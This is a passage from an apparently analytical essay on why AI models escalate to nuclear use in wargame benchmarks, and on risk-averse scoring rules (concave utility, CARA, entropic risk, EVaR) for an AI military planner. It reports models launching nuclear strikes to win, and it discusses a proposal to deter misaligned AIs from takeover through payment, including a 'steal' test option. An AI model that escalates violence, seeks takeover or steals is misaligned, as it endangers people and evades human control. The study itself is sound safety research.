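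The rival explanation is that models learned to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the classic works on nuclear strategy cover threats, commitment and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or avoiding one from the losing side. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private, so training corpora don't include those doubts. Panda and Reddie add that this literature favors victory over defeat, and they call for more writing on how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. If they are right, a model may score defeat too low even without being told to win.

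The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI built, tests what models recommend when nobody has told them to win. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the eight models gave about 380,000 answers. Depending on the model, 8 to 23% of the escalation answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use, but every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for only three models. For GPT-5.2 the increase was 4.2 percentage points. The share differed more by country, at 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

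These numbers look much less alarming than Payne's, where at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Part of the gap arises because these rates are per question, while Payne's is per game. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one use over 20 decisions would be about 33%. A low rate per question can therefore still mean a substantial risk per campaign. The models were also inconsistent, and for 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

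The benchmark is limited to single multiple-choice questions, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the results as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support, and notes that the benchmark can't show whether a difference is a bias or a sensible response to the scenario.

### One instruction, several models

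In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a ten-round game. Each model advised a country whose leadership expected it to win. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent varied whether the country was losing, level or ahead, and wrote the prompt in several languages, with 30 runs for each combination. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of four models launched.

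| Model | Losing, English | Level, English | Ahead, English | Losing, Japanese | Level, Japanese | Ahead, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 90 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 53 | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 |

With the English prompt, GPT-5.2 acted as a literal maximiser of the chance of victory would. It launched even when its country was well ahead, where a launch removed any remaining doubt. Opus, with the same prompt, never launched when the two sides were level, even though a launch would have turned a possible win into a certain one. When its side was losing, it launched nine times out of ten. It seems to treat a nuclear strike as a last resort, but to consider likely defeat a good enough reason for one. A developer who tested Opus only in English, and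 only in level or winning positions, would have seen no launches. With the Portuguese prompt, Opus launched in 30% of runs when the sides were level.

The launch, however, was certain to succeed and carried no risk for the side that made it, although it destroyed the other country. It therefore wasn't long-shot escalation. The experiment shows which models will do terrible harm to win, but not whether they would also accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for a 15% chance of victory.

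GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time in the benchmark, but launched every time in the losing position of Touchent's experiment in English. The instruction to win and the absence of retaliation probably each explain some of the difference. The framing may also explain some of it, since Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game after several models refused to answer when asked directly.

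The effect of language is harder to explain by goals. In a test with Sonnet on the winning side, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language Sonnet had to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up the moral cost of a strike, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but couldn't inspect the models' training data to check. Reasoning in Japanese isn't a reliable safeguard, because it had almost no effect on GPT-5.2 and lowered Sonnet's launch rate only from 97% to 90% when it was losing.

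These experiments make it unlikely that either the models' goals or the text they were trained on is a sufficient explanation. Models given the same instruction in the same position behaved very differently, which goals alone can't explain. With the English prompt and the sides level, Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Training text alone can't explain the results either, because GPT-5.2's was the same in Payne's quiet games as in the nuclear ones. The two may well work together, with an instruction to win leading a model to draw on the part of the literature that is about winning. Payne offers a third explanation, the training that developers use to make models helpful and harmless. Payne thinks this training gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that enough pressure can overcome, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

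League and Dawson have proposed an experiment that would settle part of the dispute. They would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary separately whether it receives a goal and whether it chooses from a menu. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. If the goal made no difference, however, the experiment couldn't show whether the literature or the developer's later training was responsible, because a single model has only one training history. Separating those two causes would require models that differ only in their training data.

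### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that a user can reduce escalation without retraining the model. They reused Rivera and colleagues' design with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, and ran the neutral scenario ten times for each setting. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. One setting was temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. With the default prompt, the average score was 6.37 at a temperature of 1, 3.96 at 0.5, and 3.33 at nearly zero, which is 48% lower than at 1.

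They also tried three short additions to the prompt at the original temperature. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to think first about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced it by 28%, to 4.61. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across the ten default runs.

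Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That seems too strong, because they tested one small model, Mistral-7B, in a scenario where no country was losing a war. Even with the best settings, its escalation scores rose over the 14 days, though by the last day they were about 40% lower than in the default runs. Lowering the temperature makes a model stick more closely to its most likely answer, which helps if nuclear use is a rare aberration, as it was for Mistral-7B. It would hardly help with GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game, where launching was the usual answer.

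The bigger gap is that Elbaum and Panter, as they acknowledge, did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A planner that always conceded would do extremely well on an escalation score. In the worked case, both HOLD and CONCEDE would count as successes, and the score might well rank CONCEDE higher. By the same measure, GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's open-ended games would look like its best results.

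None of these researchers compared concave utility, entropic risk, CVaR, chance constraints and escalation limits, or asked a model to follow any of them. The newest models they tested also have more capable successors. A direct comparison would change only the rule for ranking plans and keep the model, scenario and deadline fixed. It would allow the crisis to end in a settlement, state a score for every ending, and record concessions and settlements as carefully as nuclear strikes. The opponent would also need to be told the rule, since Payne's models learned within a few turns how much pressure GPT-5.2 would tolerate.

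## Concave utility: making further gains count for less

The mildest of the five repairs still has the planner average over outcomes, but it averages utilities instead of raw scores. The planner converts each outcome score x into a utility u(x), and its designer chooses a concave u, meaning that each further gain adds less utility than the one before. The graph of u bulges upwards, so a straight line between any two points on the curve lies below it. The line gives the expected utility of a gamble between the two outcomes, and the curve gives the utility of getting the gamble's average for certain, so the planner prefers the certain outcome. It will even accept a somewhat smaller sure amount, for example $40 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing.

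Concave utility makes a settlement more valuable relative to a gamble on victory, because a settlement scores between defeat and victory. Suppose victory scores 100, a settlement 50 and defeat 0. If utility is the square root of the score, their utilities are 10, 7.07 and 0, so a settlement is as good as a 71% chance of victory with defeat as the alternative. Under expected score, it is only as good as a 50% chance.

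Including catastrophe requires a different function, because −1000 has no real square root. One option is to add 1000 before taking the square root, so that u(x) = √(x + 1000). Victory has a utility of 33.166, a settlement 32.404, the adversary's present terms 31.780, defeat 31.623 and catastrophe 0. The expected utility of HOLD is 0.05 × 33.166 + 0.70 × 32.404 + 0.249 × 31.623 + 0.001 × 0 = 32.215.

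| Option | Expected score | Expected utility | Sure score with the same utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCEDE | 10 | 31.780 | 10 |
| HOLD | 39 | 32.215 | 37.8 |
| ESCALATE | −85 | 28.692 | −176.8 |

The planner holds, so it avoids both the long shot and needless surrender. But expected score gave the same ranking, so the curve did not change the choice. Rescaling the utilities so that defeat is 0 and victory 100 changes no choice, and it puts the present terms at 10.2, a settlement at 50.6 and catastrophe at −2,049. The planner therefore behaves exactly like an expected-score planner that counts catastrophe about twice as heavily and everything else almost as before. The curve bends gradually over 1,100 points, so it is nearly straight across the 100 points between defeat and victory.

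The planner now rates a sure settlement the same as a gamble between victory and catastrophe with a 2.3% chance of catastrophe, down from 4.5%. That is still a frightening risk of nuclear war. A more sharply bent curve would lower it further, but for a fixed list of outcomes, applying any curve is equivalent to choosing new scores. The earlier difficulty therefore remains: finding one scale that keeps the tolerated risk small and still ranks HOLD above CONCEDE. The curve also makes the planner easier to threaten, because HOLD now scores the same as CONCEDE at a catastrophe risk of 1.5% instead of 3%. A curve is mainly convenient for the designer, since a real campaign can end in thousands of ways and one function with one parameter can treat them all consistently.

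### Later decisions and free information

The planner is time consistent because it still maximises an average. At the start of the two-stage campaign, the expected utility of each policy is 0.9 × 33.166 plus 0.1 times its expected utility at the losing position. That gives 33.071 for holding if losing, 33.028 for conceding and 32.719 for escalating, the same order as before. With more stages, a policy's value is still a sum over the situations it may reach, each weighted by its probability. Increasing any term increases the sum, so the best policy at the start already contains the best choice for every later situation. This holds only if the planner always applies the same utility curve to the final outcome. If it measured gains and losses from its current position each month, it could reverse its own plans.

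An expected-utility planner also never pays to avoid free information. Suppose a report could have several results k, with probabilities P(k), and U(a, k) is the expected utility of action a given result k. The two values to compare are

without the report: the maximum over a of Σ P(k) U(a, k)

with the report: Σ P(k) × the maximum over a of U(a, k).

The report can't lower the planner's best expected utility, because the planner could always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. In the worked case, suppose the planner could learn in advance how escalation would turn out, and that this information had no bearing on how HOLD would turn out. It would escalate in the 15% of cases where escalation brings victory and hold in the rest, raising its expected utility from 32.215 to 32.358. That is equivalent to raising a guaranteed score from 37.8 to 47.0.

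The argument assumes that the report is true, and that the planner can get it without giving anything up or changing the adversary's behaviour. The last assumption is often false in a crisis, when a reconnaissance flight can itself provoke the adversary. The example also shows a limit of concave utility, which makes a planner avoid bad odds but doesn't deter it from violence that is sure to succeed. In Touchent's game, where a launch guaranteed victory, only a low enough score for destroying the other country would have stopped such a planner.

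### Concavity in the wrong quantity

If the curve is applied only to something a simulator can measure easily, such as territory, the planner's choice may not reflect the danger of nuclear war. Suppose its utility is the square root of the percentage of disputed land it holds at the end: 100 after victory, 50 after a settlement, 10 under the present terms and 0 after either defeat or a nuclear exchange. HOLD is then worth 5.45, CONCEDE 3.16 and ESCALATE 1.50. The planner is risk-averse and correctly chooses HOLD, but it treats a nuclear exchange as no worse than defeat. If the adversary withdrew the settlement and its present terms and demanded everything, HOLD would be worth 0.5, CONCEDE 0 and ESCALATE 1.5, so the planner would escalate.

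O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, makes a more general criticism. Calling someone risk-averse in the economist's sense requires a quantity whose equal steps represent equal amounts, such as dollars or hectares. A war's outcome usually combines several goals that have no common measure, so claims about a leader's risk aversion are often meaningless. Even where a suitable quantity exists, choosing a different one can change whether the same preferences count as risk-averse or risk-seeking. O'Neill imagines someone investing $10,000 for ten years whose utility is the annual interest rate raised to the power 1.5. That person is risk-seeking with respect to the rate but risk-averse with respect to the final sum, at least for rates above about 6%.

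O'Neill criticises a theory of war that places losing, the status quo and winning at equal distances on a line and then infers a leader's attitude to risk from the shape of the leader's utility. Splitting "losing" into three grades of defeat shifts the other outcomes along the line, which can reclassify a risk-averse leader as risk-seeking even though the leader would make the same choices. The same objection applies to the worked case, because nothing in the world fixes a settlement halfway between defeat and victory. If the designers set the settlement's score of 50 by asking what gamble on victory they would trade for a settlement, the score already includes their attitude to risk, and applying a concave function to it would count that attitude twice.

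Applying the curve over the wrong stretch of time causes a different failure. O'Neill compares a single coin flip that pays either $10 a day for four days or nothing with four separate daily coin flips for $10. Anyone averse to risk should prefer the separate flips. But if the planner adds up the square roots of each day's payment, both options average 6.32. Taking the square root of the four-day total gives an average of 3.16 for the single flip and 4.23 for the separate ones. A developer who wants a planner to be cautious about a simulated war as a whole therefore has to apply the curve once, to the final total, rather than to the reward on every turn.

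### A floor under losses

Concave utility protects against long shots only if utility keeps falling as outcomes get worse. If the planner has limited liability, like the survival-bandit agents, every score below 0 becomes 0. Developers can cause this unintentionally by clipping rewards to a fixed range to stabilise training. Utility is then flat below defeat and rises above it, which makes it convex around that point, so the planner gains from risk there. Facing certain defeat, it would accept a gamble with a 1% chance of victory and a 99% chance of catastrophe.

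As with expected score, the floor does no visible harm while a settlement remains likely. Now suppose the adversary rules out a settlement, and HOLD's 70% chance of settlement becomes an added chance of defeat. HOLD then has a 5% chance of victory, a 94.9% chance of defeat and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The expected utilities, using √(x + 1000), are as follows.

| Scale | CONCEDE | HOLD | ESCALATE |
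|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe at −1000 | 31.780 | 31.668 | 28.692 |
| Catastrophe scored the same as defeat | 31.780 | 31.700 | 31.854 |

With the full scale, the planner accepts the adversary's terms. With the floor, it escalates, even though its utility function is just as concave above the floor. HOLD would need a settlement chance of at least 19.8% to beat ESCALATE, compared with 20% for an expected-score planner with the same floor, so the concavity makes almost no difference.

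A utility curve that bent more sharply just above defeat would help as long as there were terms worth accepting. With utility √x and the same floor, CONCEDE is worth 3.16 and ESCALATE 1.50. But if the adversary demanded unconditional surrender and the present terms were also worth 0, victory would be the only outcome above the floor. The score would again have only two values, so no curve could prevent the gamble.

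Economists have studied the same problem in firms. *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* (Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, 1996) shows that a risk-averse firm with limited liability always takes more risk than it would if its owners had to cover every loss. When the firm's value falls below a certain level but is still positive, the firm bets for resurrection by putting as much as it can into the risky project. A losing state might make a similar bet while it still has an army.

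The square-root function has its own floor at −1000. If a full nuclear war were worse than the limited exchange that the −1000 stands for, both would have a utility of zero at best, and a planner that expected the limited exchange would assign no extra loss to risking the larger one. The designer has to add a number large enough to cover the worst possible outcome, but a larger number makes the curve straighter in the range where most decisions lie.

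### How the shape of the curve matters after losses

A losing planner has usually lost something already, and whether that affects its next decision depends on which concave function it has. Economists measure how sharply a utility function bends at a level of wealth w by

A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w),

which is called absolute risk aversion. Multiplying it by w gives relative risk aversion. The economist John Pratt set out the absolute measure and its proportional counterpart in a 1964 paper, reprinted as *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013). For a small gamble, the average gain that someone would give up to avoid the risk is about half of A times the gamble's variance.

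Under constant relative risk aversion, a person's choice about a gamble over a given fraction of their wealth does not depend on how wealthy they are. Square-root utility has this property, with a relative risk aversion of one half. Its absolute risk aversion, which applies to gambles of a fixed size, is 1/(2w), so it rises as wealth w falls. In the worked case, w is the score plus 1000, so the planner's absolute risk aversion is ten times as high at a score of −900 as at 0. Offered a coin flip to gain 100 points or lose 80, the planner accepts at 0, where the expected utility is 31.749 against 31.623 for refusing, and refuses at −900, where it is 9.307 against 10.

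Under constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, past losses don't affect a planner's choices. CARA utility functions have the form u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where α is the absolute risk aversion. A past loss of L multiplies the exponential term by e^(αL) for every option, so their ranking stays the same. With α = 0.001, a planner accepts the coin flip at any score. Independent gains and losses elsewhere also multiply every option's term by a common factor, so a separate crisis on another continent wouldn't change the planner's choices in this one. A CARA planner also doesn't need to track its running total during a campaign, whereas a square-root planner does because its risk aversion depends on that total.

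Constant relative risk aversion makes a planner more cautious after losses, which is the opposite of gambling for resurrection. This could help restrain a planner that may escalate when losing, but it also makes the planner readier to surrender as the war goes badly and readier to gamble as it goes well. CARA is more predictable, because tests in a winning position also show how the planner weighs the same gamble in a losing one.

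Human leaders may fit neither pattern. Prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and seek risk when facing losses. O'Neill cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that leaders who have lost territory, reputation or support at home tend to take excessive risks to recover them. O'Neill objects that nobody has said how much risk would be right. A planner that learned from human decisions could pick up the same tendency, and a concave utility function in its specification wouldn't necessarily remove it.

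### Thornley and MacAskill's proposal

The leading argument for giving AI systems concave utility comes from Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They worry about an AI that ends up with a goal its developers never intended, such as making paperclips, and sees a takeover as its only hope of achieving much. Their remedy is to give it something to lose, by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money largely as it likes. If the AI were risk-neutral, the payments would be impossibly large. They therefore want training to make AIs risk-averse about resources, ideally with the CARA function

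u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments.

This function never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. In their main example, a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI practically unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing, so its expected utility is at most 0.5. The AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will honour a promised payment of x dollars. It cooperates if

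0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, which means x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.

The AI would therefore prefer an offer of $394 to an even chance of ruling the universe. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand about 98% of what it could win by taking over. If the risk-averse AI were certain of being paid, $70 would be enough. But if it thought payment even slightly less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough, so the scheme can't restrain an AI that is nearly sure it would win. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and argue that weaker systems will probably come first and that humans could usefully make deals with them.

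The exact value of α may not matter much. If α is 0.000001, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for the work of a very capable AI. An AI with this α would be nearly risk-neutral over small sums. For example, it would be roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001.

Too large an α creates a different danger by making small, nearly certain gains from misconduct attractive. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.500 and theft 0.094. Theft becomes the better option once α exceeds about 0.072. As α rises further, almost any gain is nearly as good as any other, so the AI's choice depends mostly on the chance of getting something. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026)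 tests for this by counting how often a model picks the "steal" option.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA partly because an AI's attitude to risk wouldn't change as it accumulated wealth, and because trainers could tell which choice to reward without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is. They also expect the AI to keep this attitude on reflection. CARA satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can lead the AI through a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it worse off for certain. An AI with CARA preferences that dislikes each of many independent gambles will also dislike the whole set. With many other kinds of risk aversion, an AI running as thousands of copies might notice that their risks average out and act as if it were risk-neutral. Whether training on small gambles produces caution at enormous stakes is a separate, empirical question.

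### From an AI's wages to the outcome of a war

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal concerns misaligned AIs and the resources those AIs control, and doesn't directly address war outcomes. A planner could have the attitude to risk they recommend and still gamble with a country. Suppose its employer pays it $394 for victory and nothing otherwise. Its pay has only two values, so it maximises the chance of victory and picks ESCALATE. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, and compare it to hedge funds designing bonuses so that cautious traders take more risk with the fund's money. For a military planner, however, aversion to risk in the AI's own resources can't replace a sensible scoring of outcomes.

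The idea of giving the risk-taker something to lose still applies here. In the worked case, the settlement takes the place of the payment, and a credible chance of one can outweigh a gamble on victory if the planner's scale values it properly. The warning about small, sure misdeeds also applies. A planner that is too risk-averse might break a truce to seize a village it was certain to take, and so lose a good chance of a much better settlement.

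Thornley and MacAskill's value of α would not work here. The worst outcome in their basic example is $0, so they use only the part of the curve above zero. Below zero the curve falls exponentially without limit, and at a score of −1000 utility is about −22,000. HOLD's 0.1% risk of catastrophe would then reduce its expected utility to −21.7, against 0.095 for CONCEDE, so the planner would concede. Thornley and MacAskill give an even more extreme example, in which an AI with this function gives up a near-certainty of unlimited success to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000.

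For this reason they advise against combining CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of human welfare. An AI that combined the two might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible outcome, or do something drastic to prevent one. A planner that scores each outcome by how good it is for the people it serves comes close to this combination, and might concede even if its government ordered it to hold out for a settlement.

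## Entropic risk: exponential weight on bad outcomes

Entropic risk gives each outcome score an exponential weight, which grows ever faster as outcomes get worse. The value of an uncertain option X is

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)],

where E is the expectation and θ is the strength of risk aversion. This ranks options exactly as the CARA utility function 1 − e^(−θx) does, because a higher expected utility means a smaller E[exp(−θX)] and so a higher value. The logarithm only converts the result back into outcome points, so an option certain to score 10 is worth 10 at any θ. As θ approaches zero, the value approaches the expected score. As θ grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible score.

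With θ at 0.004, the weights are 0.670 for victory, 0.819 for a settlement, 1 for defeat and 54.6 for catastrophe. HOLD's average weight is 0.05 × 0.670 + 0.70 × 0.819 + 0.249 × 1 + 0.001 × 54.6 = 0.9102, so its value is −ln(0.9102)/0.004, or about 23.5. CONCEDE has a value of 10 and ESCALATE −460.5, so the planner chooses HOLD. The table shows how this changes with θ. Its last two columns give the catastrophe risk at which HOLD would tie with CONCEDE, and the risk at which a gamble between victory and catastrophe would tie with a sure settlement.

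| θ | CONCEDE | HOLD | ESCALATE | HOLD ties with CONCEDE at | Gamble ties with settlement at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected score) | 10 | 39 | −85 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 37.9 | −146.3 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.002 | 10 | 35.9 | −238.6 | 0.87% | 1.3% |
| 0.004 | 10 | 23.5 | −460.5 | 0.19% | 0.28% |
| 0.006 | 10 | −30.2 | −619.6 | 0.04% | 0.05% |

The planner doesn't escalate at any θ, because the value of ESCALATE is −85 at θ = 0 and falls as θ rises. The danger is that the planner concedes too readily. Above a θ of about 0.0048, HOLD's 0.1% risk of catastrophe is enough to make it concede. It is also easy to coerce at lower values. At θ = 0.004, an adversary only has to raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.19% to get its terms accepted.

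Just below the switching point, the planner would still accept a 0.14% risk of catastrophe to gamble on victory rather than take a sure settlement. That is only slightly better than the 0.17% it accepted when catastrophe was scored at −30,000 and outcomes were averaged as usual.

The right θ also depends on how the designer scores the worst outcome. If catastrophe scores −2000 instead of −1000, the planner starts conceding at a θ of about 0.0020, because doubling the score squares its weight. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) shows that multiplying all scores by c changes choices in the same way as multiplying θ by c. A developer who divided the scores by 100 to suit a training algorithm but left θ at 0.004 would therefore get an almost risk-neutral planner.

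### Why mean and variance mislead

A common shortcut, Pratt's approximation for small gambles, replaces the entropic value with the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. HOLD has a mean of 39 and a variance of 1,729, so at θ = 0.004 the shortcut gives 39 − 0.002 × 1,729 = 35.5, which is 12 points above the exact entropic value.

The error comes from the rare catastrophe. The shortcut keeps only the first three terms of the exponential series, in effect replacing e⁴, which is 54.6, with 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. The error grows quickly with θ. At θ = 0.01, the shortcut gives HOLD a value of 30.4, while the true value is −312. A developer relying on the shortcut would expect the planner to hold up to a θ of about 0.034, seven times the θ at which it actually switches.

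### Nature as an opponent

The same value has a second formula, which Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, give in terms of losses. In terms of scores, it is

the minimum over Q of E_Q[X] + (1/θ) D(Q‖P).

P is the planner's forecast, Q is any set of probabilities for the same outcomes, and D(Q‖P) = Σ Q ln(Q/P) is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q departs from P. The planner acts as if an adversary chose the probabilities to hurt it, subject to a penalty for moving them away from the forecast. A higher θ reduces the penalty for a given departure.

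Nature's best choice is to multiply each probability by its exponential weight and rescale the results to add up to one. For HOLD at a θ of 0.004, this raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 6.0% and lowers the chance of a settlement from 70% to 63%. The expected score falls to −24.8. The relative entropy is 0.193, so the penalty is 0.193/0.004 = 48.3 points, and adding it to the expected score again gives 23.5. For ESCALATE, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 86.5%.

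This gives even a risk-neutral developer a reason to use entropic risk, because nobody can forecast the chance of nuclear war well. If the true probabilities are Q, HOLD's true expected score is at least 23.5 − D(Q‖P)/θ. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 1%, ten times the forecast, and the extra probability is taken from defeat. The guaranteed score is then about 20, and the true expected score is 30.

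Risk aversion can also make decision-makers more aggressive, as Vitale (2013) finds in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*. The paper extends the theory in Whittle (1981), *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, to discounted costs. Whittle applied an exponential criterion to systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed shocks. In one of Vitale's examples, a risk-averse central bank reacts more strongly to inflation than a risk-neutral one. In another, a risk-averse monopolist produces more, accepting lower average profits in return for less variation.

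A military planner could use force for the same reason. Suppose a conventional raid on the adversary's missiles would end the talks but also remove the nuclear risk, guaranteeing a score of 20. An expected-score planner would still choose HOLD, which has an expected score of 39. At a θ of 0.0045, HOLD is worth only 16.2 to the entropic planner, so it would order the raid. The raid isn't a long shot if it really is safe, but a planner that overestimated its ability to remove a threat might escalate out of caution.

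### Planning over several stages

In a longer campaign, the planner works backwards from the end. Let V_t(s) be the best entropic value it can achieve from situation s at time t, and let r be the points it gains or loses in moving to the next situation, s′. Then

V_t(s) = the maximum over actions a of −(1/θ) ln Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(−θ[r + V_{t+1}(s′)]),

where the sum runs over all possible next situations. After the final move, V is zero if r already includes the final outcome score.

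Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, simplify the calculation by tracking w = −exp(−θV) instead of V:

w_t(s) = the maximum over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) e^(−θr) w_{t+1}(s′).

This is an ordinary average, except that each step's points multiply the future value instead of adding to it. Like any CARA planner, an entropic planner can ignore the points it has already won or lost.

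In the two-stage campaign, the planner first solves the losing position, where HOLD is best with a value of 23.5. At the start, it needs only that number from the later stage. The average weight is 0.9 × e^(−0.4) + 0.1 × e^(−0.004 × 23.5) = 0.694, which gives a value of 91.2. Computing the value directly from the four possible endings gives the same answer. At the start, a plan to concede if losing is worth 89.4 and a plan to escalate if losing is worth −52.6, so the three options rank the same as they do in the losing position. An earlier stage can be added the same way. If diplomacy has an 80% chance of preventing the war, and preventing it is also worth 100 points, the value before the talks is −(1/θ) ln(0.8 × e^(−0.4) + 0.2 × e^(−0.004 × 91.2)), or 98.2.

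### Why almost no other measure is consistent

Kupper and Schachermayer prove that this property nearly singles out entropic risk. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution of scores and never fall when an outcome improves. Adding a sure amount to every outcome must raise the value by that amount, and any possible loss, however unlikely, must count. The measure must also be time consistent, so that replacing a later stage with its value at that stage doesn't change the value today. Only the entropic family satisfies these conditions. The family here includes its two limits, expected score and the worst case, as well as negative values of θ, which make a planner seek risk.

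Their proof starts with a tiny coin flip and the sure payment that exactly compensates the planner for facing it. The size of that payment determines θ. A long series of such flips, each with its payment, forms a random walk. Time consistency means that the planner values the whole walk at its starting point, whatever rule decides when it stops. A suitable stopping rule can approximate almost any gamble as closely as desired, so the planner's attitude to one tiny flip determines how it values every larger gamble.

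The condition about sure amounts rules out other utility curves. Kupper and Schachermayer also show that without it, any continuous, increasing utility function gives a consistent measure, provided the planner converts expected utility back into a sure score. This is why the square-root planner was time consistent too.

Designers often want a measure to meet a stricter condition, that it doubles when all the scores double, so that the choice of units doesn't matter. Measures that have this property and also reward diversification are known as coherent. Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that the only coherent measures that can be built up stage by stage from measures of the same kind are the expected score and the worst case. CVaR is coherent but can't be built up this way.

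Shapiro and Li also offer a way around the problem by constructing, under mild conditions, later risk measures under which a given policy remains optimal. But the construction evaluates the policy on events where it does no worse than the alternatives. That makes it a weak safeguard for a military planner, because the later standard depends on the plan being evaluated.

### What discounting changes

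Planning programs often discount the future, for example by counting a point next month as 0.9 points now. Discounting doesn't make a planner inconsistent if it maximizes expected score, but under entropic risk it makes the planner gradually less risk-averse. Shrinking future scores is equivalent to shrinking θ, so after t months the planner applies a risk aversion of only θ × 0.9^t.

Suppose θ is 0.006. If the planner reaches the losing position in month 2, the effective θ is 0.00486 and it concedes. If it reaches the same position in month 3, the effective θ is 0.0044 and it holds. Hau and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only the current situation and the date, but that it can keep depending on the date even when the problem has no end. The planner also has to remember when the campaign began. If it treated month 3 as the start and applied the full 0.006, it would concede, contrary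 to its plan.

Su and colleagues avoid this by adding up rewards without discounting and assuming that the process eventually ends. Since θ stays the same, the planner faces an identical problem every time it returns to a given situation. They prove that if the best achievable value is finite, some best policy always takes the same action in the same situation. This makes a planner that may escalate when losing easier to test, because its behaviour in a losing position won't depend on the month.

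Many developers treat a discount factor of 0.9 as if it were a 10% chance that the process ends at each step. The two give the same expected score, but Su and colleagues show that they can differ greatly under entropic risk. Suppose a stalemated war loses the planner 10 points a month. With discounting, the total is −100 for certain, whatever θ is. If the war has a 10% chance of ending after each month, the average total is still −100, but the entropic value at a θ of 0.004 is −124, because it includes the risk of a very long war, which discounting leaves out.

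Uncertainty about the forecast itself is harder to handle. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study planners that average over chance events but apply a risk measure to their uncertainty about the probabilities. They find that, with discounting and under fairly general conditions, the only risk measures that depend on the distribution alone and allow stage-by-stage planning are the average, the worst case and the best case. Moderate caution about a doubtful forecast therefore requires a more complicated method, such as tracking extra information about the past.

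### EVaR: searching over θ

θ is hard to interpret, and few officials could say whether 0.004 is reasonable. Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, replaces it with a level α between 0 and 1, where a smaller α means more caution. Su and colleagues define it as

EVaR = the maximum over θ > 0 of [entropic risk at θ + (1/θ) ln α].

If no θ reaches the maximum, EVaR is the limit that the values approach. To optimise it, a program solves the entropic problem for many values of θ and keeps the policy with the highest total. The imagined opponent now has a fixed limit on relative entropy, ln(1/α), instead of a penalty for it, and EVaR is the lowest expected score the opponent can cause within that limit. EVaR doubles when all the scores double, and Hau and colleagues note that it is never higher than CVaR at the same level.

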